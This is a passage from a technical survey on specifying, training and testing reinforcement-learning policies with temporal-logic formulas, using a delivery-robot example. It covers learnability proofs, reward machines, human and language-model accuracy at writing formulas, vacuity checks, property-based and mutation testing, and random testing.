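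Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary. Their proof uses two environments that look the same until something rare happens. We can picture each as a robot at a gate with two buttons. Each press of the correct button opens the gate with probability p, and each press of the wrong button jams the gate forever with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The correct button is on the left in one environment and on the right in the other. The requirement is F open, and a robot that keeps pressing the correct button satisfies it with probability 1.

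If the robot has pressed buttons N times and nothing has happened, it has learned nothing about which environment it is in. Whatever policy it then produces can be near-optimal in at most one of them, so in at least one environment it fails with probability at least one half. The probability that nothing happens in N presses is (1 − p)^N. To keep the overall probability of failure at or below δ, we therefore need

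½ (1 − p)^N ≤ δ, which gives N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this comes to 161 presses if p is 0.01, about 16,000 if p is 0.0001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be as small as we like, no fixed number of presses is enough for every gate.

Yang and colleagues then extend this to every formula that is not finitary. Each such formula has a pattern of events that can repeat any number of times without settling whether the formula is satisfied. They label the states of the two environments with that pattern, so that satisfying the formula becomes the same problem as opening the gate. For G ¬fallen, the pattern is another step without a fall.

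A deadline removes the difficulty. If the gate has to open within eight presses, even the right button works with a probability of at most 8p. With ε = 0.05, every policy is therefore within ε of the best one when p is below 0.00625. For any larger p, 257 presses are enough when δ is 0.1. The general proof for finitary formulas reduces the problem to maximising total reward over a fixed number of steps, for which PAC algorithms already existed.

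Yang and colleagues also ran several published LTL learning algorithms on environments like the gate, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time kept growing as p fell. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety requirements. They explain that tiny changes in an environment can reverse the right choice. A robot that patrols a ledge forever with no risk of falling is safe, but if each step has a 0.1% risk, it will eventually fall with probability 1. No finite number of safe steps can rule out a risk that small.

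The theorem covers the worst case over all environments. If an engineer knows that p is at least 0.01, 161 presses are enough. Algorithms can also converge without a PAC guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proved that an agent can learn an optimal policy for any LTL formula in the limit of unlimited experience. The result doesn't show when to stop training and rely on the policy.

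### Objectives beyond true and false

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) extends the positive half of the result to objectives that give each run a score. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for any ε > 0, there is an H such that runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Every such objective is PAC-learnable. If a program can also compute the score to any desired accuracy, learning takes a bounded amount of computation as well as a bounded number of samples.

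The proof cuts off every run after H steps and scores it as if it continued in some fixed way. This changes each score by at most ε, so the best policy for the shortened task scores within 2ε of the best policy for the original task, when both are scored on the original. Existing algorithms can solve the shortened task if the state includes the history so far.

Discounted reward is uniformly continuous because discounting shrinks late rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step 917 changes the total by less than 0.01. F dock is not uniformly continuous, because a robot that waits in the hall for H steps and then docks scores 1, while one that waits forever scores 0, however large H is. An LTL formula scores every run as 0 or 1, so two scores that differ by less than 1 must be equal. Therefore, only finitary LTL formulas are uniformly continuous,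 which matches the earlier theorem. For objectives in general, uniform continuity is sufficient but not necessary.

### Turning a formula into a reward

Training algorithms usually need rewards, so researchers translate formulas into them. Alur and colleagues describe the common recipe:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels of the run and changes state as it goes.
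2. Combine the automaton with the environment, so that each new state is a pair such as (hall, pending).
3. Attach rewards to the transitions of the combined system.
4. Run a standard learning algorithm on the result.

The automaton for ¬fallen U dock has three states: pending, met and failed. An eight-step deadline splits "pending" into eight states that count down the steps left. Adding a reward of 1 for moving from pending to met, and 0 for every other transition, turns the automaton into a reward machine. A reward machine provides the memory that a Markov reward lacks. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, a function that updates the state after each transition, and a function that assigns a reward.

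Without discounting, the average total reward from this machine equals the probability of meeting the requirement, which is 0.98 for the edge policy and about 0.992 for the hall policy. Training should now produce the hall policy, and the designer has no fall penalty to tune.

Most algorithms discount rewards, however, and this can again make the wrong policy earn more. Suppose the requirement is ¬fallen U dock with no deadline, so that the hall policy succeeds with certainty. With a discount factor of 0.99, the hall policy earns 0.980 on average and the edge policy earns 0.970, which is the right order. But if each attempt to leave the hall succeeds a quarter of the time instead of half, the hall policy earns only 0.961. The edge policy now earns more, even though it falls in 2% of deliveries and the hall policy always docks. A discount factor closer to 1 would restore the right order, but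 the order would reverse again if leaving the hall took long enough.

For requirements of the form "eventually reach the target", Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine with discounted rewards gives the right optimal policy for all transition probabilities, even with unlimited memory. The same holds for safety requirements. Some published methods do preserve the optimal policy once a discount factor or similar setting is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the unknown probabilities, so in practice people choose a large value without knowing whether it is large enough.

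With a fixed deadline, the designer can avoid the problem by giving the reward on the eighth step, however early the robot docked. Every successful delivery then has the same discount, so policies with a higher probability of success rank higher.

Another option is to maximise the average reward per step over an infinite run. If the machine gives a reward of 1 on every step after the robot docks, the long-run average is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Alur and colleagues proved that this works for all reachability and safety requirements. They also showed that it fails for G F charger if the machine reads only the labels, because a robot that keeps returning to the charger, but less and less often, satisfies the formula but gets a low average reward. They left open whether a machine that also reads the environment's states would work for every LTL formula.

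*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* answered that it can. The machine needs memory, because in the petrol-station example a single visit makes no difference to the average of an infinite run. Rewarding the agent for staying in a region where it could satisfy the formula doesn't work, since a robot could stay near the charger and never use it. The construction instead picks out small sets of states, with one prescribed action in each state, such that following those actions forever satisfies the formula. It rewards the agent only while the agent follows them.

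STL formulas are harder to translate because they depend on real time and on everything measured so far. Bozkurt and colleagues' reward machine keeps a list of timers. For example, if a robot has to return to a region within one second of leaving it, each departure starts a new timer. In simulated control tasks, their agents satisfied long formulas more often than agents that used robustness values as rewards. They also proved that a policy with the maximum average return of 1 satisfies its formula with probability 1.

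### Testing a policy trained on its formula

Few trained policies reach a return of exactly 1, and the proof by Bozkurt and colleagues guarantees nothing for lower returns. Alur and colleagues proved that no step-by-step translation of safety requirements into discounted rewards can ensure that a policy with nearly the best reward also has nearly the best probability of staying safe. Yang, Littman and Carbin showed in 2023 that many discounted substitutes for LTL formulas are PAC-learnable, but the guarantee applies to the substitute, not the original formula.

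Even the best available policy can miss the 99% threshold. If the hall were more crowded and the robot got through on only 40% of attempts, the hall policy would meet the eight-step deadline in 97.2% of deliveries. The edge policy would then be the best available, at 98%.

Gross and Spieker give an example of how large the gap can be. They trained an agent to avoid two moving obstacles on a grid. The agent received a reward of 100 for every step without a collision, and the episode ended at the first collision, so the reward penalised exactly the event they later checked. After 7,749 training episodes, the policy still had an 84% probability of a collision within 100 steps. That is high enough to reject this policy, but it does not show whether a better one exists.

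Finally, the formula and the labels can be wrong in ways that training cannot reveal. An agent that learns from a faulty dock sensor may find places where the sensor reports a docking that never happened. The automaton would then count the delivery as a success, and so would any test that used the same sensor. A tester therefore needs to check docking independently, for example with a camera or a person at the dock.

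## Checking that the formula means what was intended

A second sensor at the dock can expose a faulty label but not a faulty formula. If the formula accepts a fall, every test based on it will pass a robot that falls, so somebody has to compare the formula with what the engineer meant. The obvious way is to read the formula carefully, and researchers have measured how well that works.

### How well people judge formulas

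In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge STL formulas for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who stood still. Each participant saw a starting position and a formula that restricted the blue team's plans, and had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win. They could answer that the formula was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan satisfied it and still lost.

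Participants judged 30 cases each and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would get 33% right. Half of the formulas were valid, so a person who approved every formula would get about 50% right, more than the average participant.

Participants saw some formulas as raw symbols, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols are probably not the main problem. Participants tended to approve formulas. They were right more often than wrong about valid ones, but the reverse was true for formulas that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped once they found a winning plan instead of checking whether any losing plan existed. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but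 they were just as confident when they were wrong.

In the follow-up *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether working through examples helps. Their 55 participants each judged ten formulas for a similar game and could answer only "valid" or "invalid". A control group simply answered. Everyone else had to draw three winning traces that satisfied the formula before answering "valid", or one losing trace that satisfied it before answering "invalid". For some of these people, a program also rejected any trace that violated the formula.

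Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The control group scored 62%, the people who drew traces without feedback 66%, and those who drew them with feedback 67%. These differences were not significant, but drawing traces roughly doubled the time people spent. The rise from 45% to 65% between the two studies is not evidence of progress, since guessing between two answers scores 50%.

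The drawings help to explain the result. Without feedback, 34% of the traces violated the formula they were meant to satisfy. Even correct drawings could mislead, because three winning traces do not rule out a losing one. One participant's better strategy was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

### From grid games to engineering

Neither study measured engineers at work. Most participants came from the general public and had just learned both the notation and the game. An engineer knows the robot, has more time and can use software tools. But formulas for real systems are often longer, and Siu and colleagues point out that even experts in formal methods rarely practise judging formulas by hand. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of an engineer's error rate.

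Evidence on the tendency to approve is mixed. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), in which logic students and researchers who knew LTL judged whether single traces satisfied a formula. These participants did better than the grid-game players. Their right answers significantly outnumbered their wrong ones in every case but one, which involved traces that violated the formula. But Hurley and colleagues found that people were about equally accurate on valid and invalid formulas. *Little Tricky Logic* also found that participants made more mistakes translating English into LTL, which is what engineers usually need to do, than translating LTL into English.

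People do much better with a narrower question. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system that shows users video clips of a reinforcement-learning driving agent. Users describe the clips they want through drop-down menus, and the system turns each request into a finite-trace LTL formula. Forty people with no training in logic answered six multiple-choice questions in which they matched requests to clips or descriptions. On four of the questions, about 90% answered correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring a condition on the middle of the clip.

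The menus made the task easier by allowing only a few simple patterns. The question was also different, because a person can check one clip by looking at it, whereas a formula may allow millions of plans. It makes sense to let a computer search those plans and to ask people about single examples.

### Formulas written by language models

An engineer can also ask a language model to translate an English requirement into a formula. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on this task, using 15 requirements from published software documents. Each model translated every requirement five times in separate sessions, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. First-attempt accuracy ranged from 0.63 for GPT 5-mini to 0.83 for GPT 5.2. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

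The averages hide one requirement on which only 5 of the 30 translations were correct, a rate of 0.17. Four of the six models failed it in all five attempts. It states that a manual override is allowed except during two special conditions. GPT 5-mini produced

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p),

where *a* means that an automatic mode is active, *e* and *h* are the special conditions, and *p* means that the system permits the override. An implication is false only if its left side is true and its right side is false. Suppose condition *e* begins and the system still permits the override. The left side contains ¬e, so it is now false, which makes the implication true. The formula therefore accepts the behaviour that the requirement forbids.

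The delivery robot's specification could have the same problem. "The robot may take the edge route except when the floor is wet" might become G(¬wet → allowed), which permits the route on dry floors but doesn't forbid it on wet ones. A robot that may take the edge route on any floor therefore satisfies the formula. Ruling this out requires adding G(wet → ¬allowed).

The models also often mistranslated a rule that only the person who started a call may talk while everyone else may only listen. Many translations covered just one of the two roles. But all 30 translations were correct for a longer, more complicated requirement to retry a failed setup until one of several stopping conditions occurs, probably because its wording follows the structure of an "until" formula.

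*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. GPT-4o, an older model, translated only 49 correctly without help. It identified 98.5% of the basic facts, and 89% of its formulas were valid LTL, so most of the errors lay in how it combined the facts. For instance, one requirement stated that a navigation system "will be set" to one of four outputs in a certain mode. GPT-4o left out the "eventually" operator, so its formula required the output immediately. Ma and colleagues call such cases silent failures, because the formula is well formed and tools report no error.

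GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 88.4% when it broke each sentence into a tree of conditions, which a program then translated by fixed rules. The study excluded requirements with explicit times, so it does not cover deadlines like the robot's.

Experts' formulas need checking too. In one example requirement from Ma and colleagues, the system must average two navigation modules unless it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. Their reference formula expresses "unless" with U. Under the usual definition, U also requires one of those events to happen eventually, so a vehicle that correctly averaged the two modules forever would violate the formula.

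Some engineers cannot send confidential requirements to an outside service, so they need a small model that runs on their own computers. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) supplied such models with similar solved examples and forced their output to follow LTL grammar. On 70 requirements, the best model's accuracy rose from 68.5% to 78.6%. The model scored 75% on a harder set of 36, but only 50% after the researchers removed stored examples that closely matched the test. Counting other reasonable readings of the requirements as correct raised that score to 64%.

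"Whenever a and b do not hold" can mean that both are false or that at least one is. "Every request is followed by a grant" leaves open whether the grant may come in the same step. A better model can't resolve these ambiguities, because the right reading depends on what the requirement's writer meant.

### Contradictions

Software can check some properties of a formula without information about what its author meant. A satisfiability checker searches for a trace that satisfies the formula. If none exists, the formula contradicts itself, and the checker can return a small part of it that is contradictory on its own.

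Andresel and colleagues tried this on three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The combined formula is

G(request → F granted) ∧ G ¬granted ∧ F request.

The last part guarantees a request, the first then requires a grant, and the middle part forbids that grant. Any two parts are compatible, so an engineer who checked them only in pairs would miss the conflict.

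The check can also expose translation errors. When the researchers changed the second requirement to "no request shall be granted", the model wrote G ¬request, which means nobody ever makes a request. This contradicts F request, so the checker still reported a conflict, and the conflicting parts showed where the mistranslation was. When they worded the requirement as "requests are never granted", however, one version of the tool translated all three requirements correctly but joined them with "or" instead of "and". A trace then has to satisfy only one of them, which hides the conflict.

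### Vacuous truth

A formula can also be true for an uninteresting reason. For example, "every request is eventually followed by a grant", or G(request → F grant), holds in any system where nobody sends a request. *LASA* (2025), a paper on checking computer chips, uses this example to define vacuous satisfaction. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) explains that a system can in this way pass a model checker without meeting the intended requirement. Vacuity checks are now standard in commercial model checkers, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), but the handwritten checks that software agents must pass have no equivalent.

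*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a test in which the engineer rewrites the formula so that "not" applies only to basic facts, then replaces one fact, or its negation, with "false". If the trace still satisfies the altered formula, the replaced part did not affect the result. For example, G(request → F grant) becomes G(¬request ∨ F grant), and replacing *grant* with "false" leaves G ¬request, which a trace satisfies only if it contains no requests.

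The same test can catch the faulty rule about wet floors. G(¬wet → allowed) is equivalent to G(wet ∨ allowed), which becomes G allowed when *wet* is replaced with "false". If the robot always has permission in a recording that covers both wet and dry floors, the recording also satisfies G allowed. The check then reports that *wet* made no difference, which should worry an engineer who wrote the rule because of wet floors. But if the robot loses permission on some wet floors and keeps it on others, G allowed is false and the check misses the problem.

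Some formulas contain a part that could be deleted without changing the meaning. The 2016 paper gives the example F[0,10](speed > 100 ∨ F[0,10] speed > 80), where the intervals are in seconds. The first condition is redundant because a speed above 100 is also above 80. Its presence suggests that the engineer wrote a wrong number or misplaced an operator.

A correct rule can pass vacuously. For example, a rule about wet floors has nothing to test in the 96% of ordinary deliveries when the floor is dry. The tester should count the wet-floor deliveries separately, because 100 passes may include only about four of them.

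### Requirements that no policy can meet

A formula without contradictions can still be impossible for the robot to satisfy. For example, G ¬hall ∧ G ¬ledge ∧ F dock requires the robot to reach the dock without using either route. A satisfiability checker would accept this formula, because the trace start, dock satisfies it and the checker has no model of the building. A realizability check determines whether some controller could satisfy the formula however the environment behaves. Newcomb and Ochoa mention FRET, a tool that translates requirements written in structured English and can run this check.

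Whether any policy can satisfy the delivery robot's requirement depends on the threshold. The hall policy's 99.2% is the best any policy can achieve, so no policy could meet a threshold of 99.5%. These figures apply to deliveries as a whole, and a later section covers whether a policy could have passed a particular test case.

### Example traces and altered formulas

A formula can pass the checks so far and still mean something quite different from what the engineer wanted. One way to detect this is to have a program generate some traces that satisfy the formula and some that violate it, and have a person label each one acceptable or unacceptable. It is sensible to hide whether a trace satisfies the formula until the person has labeled it, since seeing the result may incline them to agree with it. If the label and the formula conflict, one of them is wrong, or nobody has decided what the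 requirement should be in that case.

The most useful traces are close to the boundary between passing and failing. Hurley and colleagues suggest generating varied traces with small robustness values, and Siu and colleagues suggest asking people to choose between several formulas instead of approving one. Neither group has tested its suggestion. A second experiment by Amitai and colleagues gives some indirect support for choosing examples deliberately. Graduate students had to work out what triggered a fault in a driving agent. Of the eight who could request particular clips, six revised their first guess and four of those got closer to the answer. Of the five who watched preselected clips, only one revised her guess, and she did worse. The groups were tiny, and the students were judging an agent, not a formula.

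The engineer can test the examples by making a small change to the formula, such as a different operator or deadline. If the changed formula still agrees with every label, the examples cannot distinguish it from the original. The program should then find a trace on which the two formulas differ and present it to the person to label. Andresel and colleagues describe an earlier tool, LLMon, that uses such traces to resolve ambiguous requirements.

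### A flawed formula for the robot

Suppose an engineer expresses the robot's requirement as "within eight steps, if the robot has not fallen, it is at the dock" and writes

F≤8 (¬fallen → dock).

The formula is not contradictory, since the trace start, hall, dock satisfies it. But the trace start, ledge, fallen also satisfies it, although the delivery never reaches the dock. The vacuity check detects this problem by replacing *dock* with "false". Since the implication is equivalent to fallen ∨ dock, the replacement leaves F≤8 fallen, which the second trace still satisfies.

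The realizability check gives another warning. Every edge delivery ends after two steps, either at the dock or in a fall, so the edge policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, compared with 0.992 for the hall policy. An engineer who knows about the wet ledge should be suspicious of the edge policy's perfect score. Training on this formula would favour the edge policy.

Next, a person labels some traces, and the engineer compares the labels with the original formula and two altered versions.

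| Trace | Person's label | F≤8 (¬fallen → dock) | F≤8 (¬fallen ∧ dock) | ¬fallen U≤8 dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start, hall, dock | acceptable | true | true | true |
| start, ledge, fallen | unacceptable | true | false | false |
| start, hall seven times, dock | acceptable | true | true | true |
| start, hall eight times, dock | unacceptable | false | false | false |
| start, ledge, fallen, dock | unacceptable | true | true | false |

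The fall in the second row rules out the original formula. Changing "if" to "and" fixes that row, and the new formula is correct for every trace this robot can produce, because its episodes end when it falls. The last row describes a robot that gets up and continues to the dock. If the engineer switches to such a robot, only the "until" formula will still match the labels.

The two long traces test the eight-step deadline. They take eight and nine steps, so a limit of seven would reject the acceptable one, and a limit of nine would accept the late one. Without these traces, all three limits would fit the labels.

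The dropped parcel stays hidden, because none of these traces records it. Video clips would give the person a better chance of noticing it.

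## Testing the environment and the learning code

Once the formula is correct, it is sensible to test the environment and the learning code before testing the policy. The environment computes the result of each action, and the learning code uses those results to produce the policy. A mistake in either program can send the robot over the ledge, and an engineer cannot tell from the fall which program is wrong. Training a new policy with the same programs repeats the mistake.

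*Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaffari, 2025) describes a program for drones that search for targets. Each drone can turn by at most 30 degrees, but the collision-avoidance code sets a turn of 180 degrees. A test that checks every turn against the limit would find this error without any training. Mistakes in the learning code are harder to notice because a wrong update usually stores a wrong number without crashing the program, and the only symptom may be slow or unstable learning.

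### Laws for the environment

*Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning* (Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2023) derives tests from a formal definition of a reinforcement-learning problem. The definition extends the states, actions, transitions and rewards of an MDP with a finite set of states that the agent can observe, a function O that maps every environment state to one of them, and a rule for which observable states end an episode. The main example is a car that must brake before an obstacle. The car's position and speed can take any value within a range, but the agent sees both rounded down to a multiple of five, which leaves 12 observable states.

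The definition leads to laws that any correct environment must obey. The programmer adds further laws for the particular problem.

| Law | Applies to |
|---|---|
| Every environment state maps to an observable state | any problem |
| No episode starts in a final state | any problem |
| Every step leads to a state that maps to an observable state | any problem |
| Every episode ends within a chosen number of steps | any problem with episodes |
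| Braking never moves the car backwards | the car |
| At the same position, a lower speed never earns a lower reward | the car |

Formally, the third law states that for all states s and s′ and every action a, if s′ can follow s when the agent takes a, then O(s′) is in the set of observable states.

The law about moving backwards is worth testing, though it may look obvious, because the usual formula for constant braking can break it. Under that formula, a car with speed v and deceleration b moves vt − bt²/2 in t seconds. At 1 m/s and 10 m/s², this puts the car 4 m behind its starting point after one second, although a real car would have stopped after a tenth of a second. Varshosaz and colleagues report that this law and two similar ones reflect real bugs in their first model of the car.

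They check the laws by property-based testing, which Claessen and Hughes introduced in 2000. The programmer writes each law as a short function that returns true or false, and writes generators for random states and actions. A testing library then evaluates the law on several hundred random inputs and reports any violation.

The law about episode length needs a high limit because the delivery robot can wait in the hall for any length of time. With a limit of eight steps, correct code would break the law in one of every 128 hall deliveries, compared with about one in 537 million with a limit of 30 steps.

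### One Q-learning update

Q-learning is a common learning algorithm that, in its simplest form, keeps a table of values. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward the agent will earn if it takes action a in state s and the best actions afterwards. When a step earns reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm changes one entry:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × best value in s′ − Q(s, a)).

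Here γ is the discount factor and α is the step size, which sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate.

Suppose the delivery robot takes the hall route, and the table gives that choice a value of 2. The step's reward is −1, and the table's best value in the hall is 8. With no discount (γ = 1) and a step size of 0.5, the new estimate is −1 + 8 = 7, which is 5 more than the old value, so the entry rises by half of 5, to 4.5. The hall's true value is also 8, so repeating the update moves the entry towards 7, the hall policy's average total reward.

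The related algorithms SARSA and Expected SARSA use different next values. Suppose the hall offered a second action worth 4, and the robot explored by picking an action at random 20% of the time. It would take the better action 90% of the time and the worse one 10%. SARSA uses the value of the action the robot actually picks next, so the new entry is 4.5 with probability 0.9 and 2.5 with probability 0.1. Expected SARSA uses the average next value, 7.6, so the new entry is always 4.3.

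Textbooks draw these differences as backup diagrams, which show how many steps an algorithm looks ahead and which values it uses at the end. Varshosaz and colleagues turned the diagrams into a small formal language. An expression lists the look-ahead steps and ends with the type of update:

- **SARSA:** sample, then update with a sample.
- **Two-step SARSA:** sample, sample, then update with a sample.
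- **Expected SARSA:** sample, then update with an expectation.

Each expression has an exact mathematical meaning, so it defines the algorithm's update. The researchers wrote an interpreter, a program that carries out any such expression, and used it as an oracle. The main law for the learning code requires its new values to have the same probability distribution as the interpreter's for every table, state and action. The interpreter can also test Q-learning's update, because all three algorithms make the same update when the policy always takes the best action.

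Since the updates can be random, the test has to compare samples. It draws new values from the code and the interpreter, and passes if the average difference is very probably close to zero. But SARSA's average in the example is 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 4.3, the same as Expected SARSA's, so code that implements one algorithm instead of the other would pass. The researchers acknowledge that their tests don't compare variances, which would take many more samples.

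Another law concerns exploration. An agent that has n actions and picks one at random with probability ε should take something other than the best action with probability ε(1 − 1/n). The paper's simplified test only checks that this rate is below ε, so an agent that never explored would also pass.

### A fault at the end of an episode

Docking ends the delivery, so no later reward is possible and the update's target should be the docking reward alone. Suppose the robot is in the hall, where the entry for going on is 8, and it docks for a reward of 9. With a learning rate of 0.5, the correct new value is 8 + 0.5 × (9 − 8) = 8.5. A programmer might mistakenly add the best value of the next state to the target after every step, including docking.

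If the table's entries for the dock are 0, the faulty code also computes 8.5. Programs commonly start with a table of zeros, so a test on a new table would pass. A property-based test fills the table with random values instead. If the dock's entry is 4, the faulty code estimates 9 + 4 = 13 and stores 10.5. This breaks the law that after a step into a final state, the new value must be Q(s, a) + α × (r − Q(s, a)).

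The law has to mention final states explicitly. For algorithms that look several steps ahead, Varshosaz and colleagues list textbook formulas that stop at the end of the episode, but the interpreter they print does not check whether the episode has ended. It would store 10.5, the same wrong value as the faulty code, so using it as the oracle would pass the faulty code and reject correct code.

With zeros in the table, the fault would do no harm during training either. It becomes harmful if a neural network replaces the table, because the network's output for the dock may not be 0. It is also harmful if the simulator restarts automatically and returns the start of the next delivery as the next state.

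Suppose the simulator restarts this way, and the designer has set the fall penalty to 100, well above the 40 needed to favour the hall. With a discount factor of 0.99, correct code would learn values of 6.8 for the hall route and 5.7 for the edge. The faulty code treats all deliveries as one endless run, which favours short routes because they leave time for more deliveries. It learns 286.4 for the hall and 288.0 for the edge, so the robot takes the edge.

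Testing the policy would reveal falls in 2% of deliveries, and the designer would probably blame the penalty. Raising the penalty above about 157 would produce the hall policy but leave the fault in the code. Programmers make this kind of mistake in practice. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) collected real faults from programming forums and code repositories, and found both missing checks for final states and wrong end-of-episode signals.

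### How many planted faults the laws detect

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as "less than" in place of "greater than". The mutation score is the percentage of mutants that the tests detect.

Varshosaz and colleagues measured their tests this way on eight example problems. The tests scored at least 90% on six of them, 77% on the MountainCar task, and 73% on a controller for drinking-water pumps. The pump controller was the largest example, with 92,160 observable states, and the closest to industrial use, so the scores for the small problems may overstate how well the tests would work on real projects. The tests missed some faults because the generators rarely produced extreme values. In the pump controller, they missed others that changed conditions with overlapping ranges,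 which made the changes hard to detect.

Almost half of all the mutants failed the generic tests, which the researchers wrote once for every problem in their library. A programmer with a new problem gets these tests without writing any laws, although the generators take some work (68 lines of code for all the examples). On the pump controller, however, the generic tests detected less than 48% of the mutants.

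The evidence for the learning algorithms is weaker. The researchers' tool could not change arithmetic in their programming language, so they used a script to plant 11 arithmetic faults in SARSA and Expected SARSA. The compiler rejected the five that swapped multiplication and division. The tests detected all six that swapped addition and subtraction, but these faults are much more obvious than a missing check for the end of an episode.

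Statistical tests also fail occasionally on correct code. Looser thresholds reduce these false alarms but leave more faults undetected. Varshosaz and colleagues chose their thresholds by trial and error.

### Faults in the training set-up

Correct code can still train a policy that breaks its requirement, as it does with the robot's original fall penalty of 5. A poor discount factor or too little training can also produce a bad policy without breaking any of the laws above. In these cases, an engineer depends on tests of the trained policy. Mutation testing can evaluate those tests too, by introducing a fault before training begins.

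Thomas and colleagues derived 15 kinds of planted fault from the real ones they collected and built eight into their tool, μPRL. Examples are changing the discount factor, cutting training short and changing when learning starts. For each setting of a fault, they trained ten pairs of agents, with one healthy and one faulty agent in each pair. Both agents in a pair used the same random seed, so they trained on the same sequence of starting situations. They then ran both agents on test cases, counted successes and failures, and applied Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both agents have the same true failure rate. A pair counts as detected if this probability is below 5%, and a fault counts as detected if at least half the pairs are.

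With 50 test cases, this standard is demanding. If the healthy agent fails one case, the faulty agent must fail at least eight. On average, the edge policy would fail about 1 delivery in 50 and the hall policy about 0.4, so the test would almost never distinguish them.

The researchers left out faults that made no detectable difference even on the training situations, and faults so severe that almost any test would reveal them. They used the rest to compare a weak set of tests with a strong one. The weak set contained the 50 situations, out of 200 random ones, in which the healthy agent stayed furthest from failing. The strong set contained situations for which a neural network predicted failure.

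| Task and learning algorithm | Detected by weak tests | Detected by strong tests |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (DQN) | 66% | 71% |
| Landing a spacecraft (PPO) | 8% | 73% |
| Parking a car (SAC) | 20% | 95% |
| Controlling a humanoid robot (SAC) | 0% | 17% |

The weak tests would have given false confidence in most of these tasks. On the humanoid robot, even the strong tests missed 83% of the faulty agents that remained in the comparison. For the strong tests, the researchers trained a separate neural network for each planted fault, an advantage that an engineer would lack.

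### Randomness between training runs

Fisher's test can show that two particular agents differ, but not that the fault caused the difference, because two healthy agents trained with the same code can perform very differently. In *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023) trained 20 healthy agents with the DQN algorithm to balance a pole. Their average total reward was 414 out of a possible 500, with a standard deviation of 143, so a faulty agent that scored 300 would not stand out.

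A faulty agent can outperform the healthy agent it is paired with. Thomas and colleagues discard such pairs before they compute the share detected. If a fault made the agent better in six pairs out of ten, two detections among the other four would be enough to count the fault as detected. When they used a different statistical method, 88% of their verdicts stayed the same.

Tambon and colleagues compared three rules for detecting a planted fault, using 20 healthy and 20 faulty agents in each setting. The first rule compares healthy and faulty agents in pairs and detects a fault if the faulty agent earns less than 90% of the healthy one's reward in at least 80% of pairs. The second compares the rewards of the two groups with a statistical test. The third tests whether the healthy and faulty groups differ more from each other than samples of healthy agents differ from one another.

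Whether a fault was detected often depended on the rule used. When the researchers added noise to the rewards of pole-balancing agents trained with the A2C algorithm, only 25% of pairs showed a clear drop, so the first rule missed the fault, while the other two detected it. In one of the spacecraft settings, 60% of pairs showed a drop, but none of the rules detected the fault.

One of the planted faults removes the final state of an episode from the agent's training, much like the fault in the docking example. The second rule missed it in five of six combinations of task and algorithm, and the third missed it in two. These comparisons needed 40 trained agents for each combination, whereas the law about final states can reveal the docking fault in a single update.

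## Generating test cases that make the policy fail

In experiments by Thomas and colleagues, hard starting situations exposed more faults than easy ones, so testers need to choose situations well. The simplest method is to draw them at random. Guided methods use the results of earlier runs to choose the next run, and most need something extra, such as a formula, a log of the training runs or control over the simulator's random numbers.

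### Random testing

Random testing needs only a simulator in which the tester can set the starting situation. Many simulators don't allow this. Gimitest, the tool by Gross and colleagues, makes it possible by wrapping the functions that reset the simulator and advance it by a step.

If each test fails with probability p, then n independent tests find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

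The delivery robot's edge policy falls in 2% of ordinary deliveries, so 114 random deliveries have a 90% chance of including at least one fall. If the tester wets the floor in half of the tests, 25% of all tests end in a fall, and eight tests give about the same chance. The 25% overstates the failure rate in the building because real floors are wet much less often.

A tester needs 2.3 million random runs for a 90% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million runs. Whether that is practical depends on the simulator's speed. In 12 hours of random testing, Kang and colleagues completed about 445,000 runs of the two-legged BipedalWalker robot (a tenth of a second each) but only 2,377 runs of the CARLA driving simulator (18 seconds each). At those speeds, 2.3 million runs would take about 62 hours for the walking robot and 16 months for the car.

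### Lowering the robustness value

Random testing learns nothing from a run that passes. If the requirement is an STL formula, however, every run also has a robustness value, and the tester can look for inputs that lower it. This method is called falsification. It searches for the test case x that minimises

ρ(φ, trace(x)),

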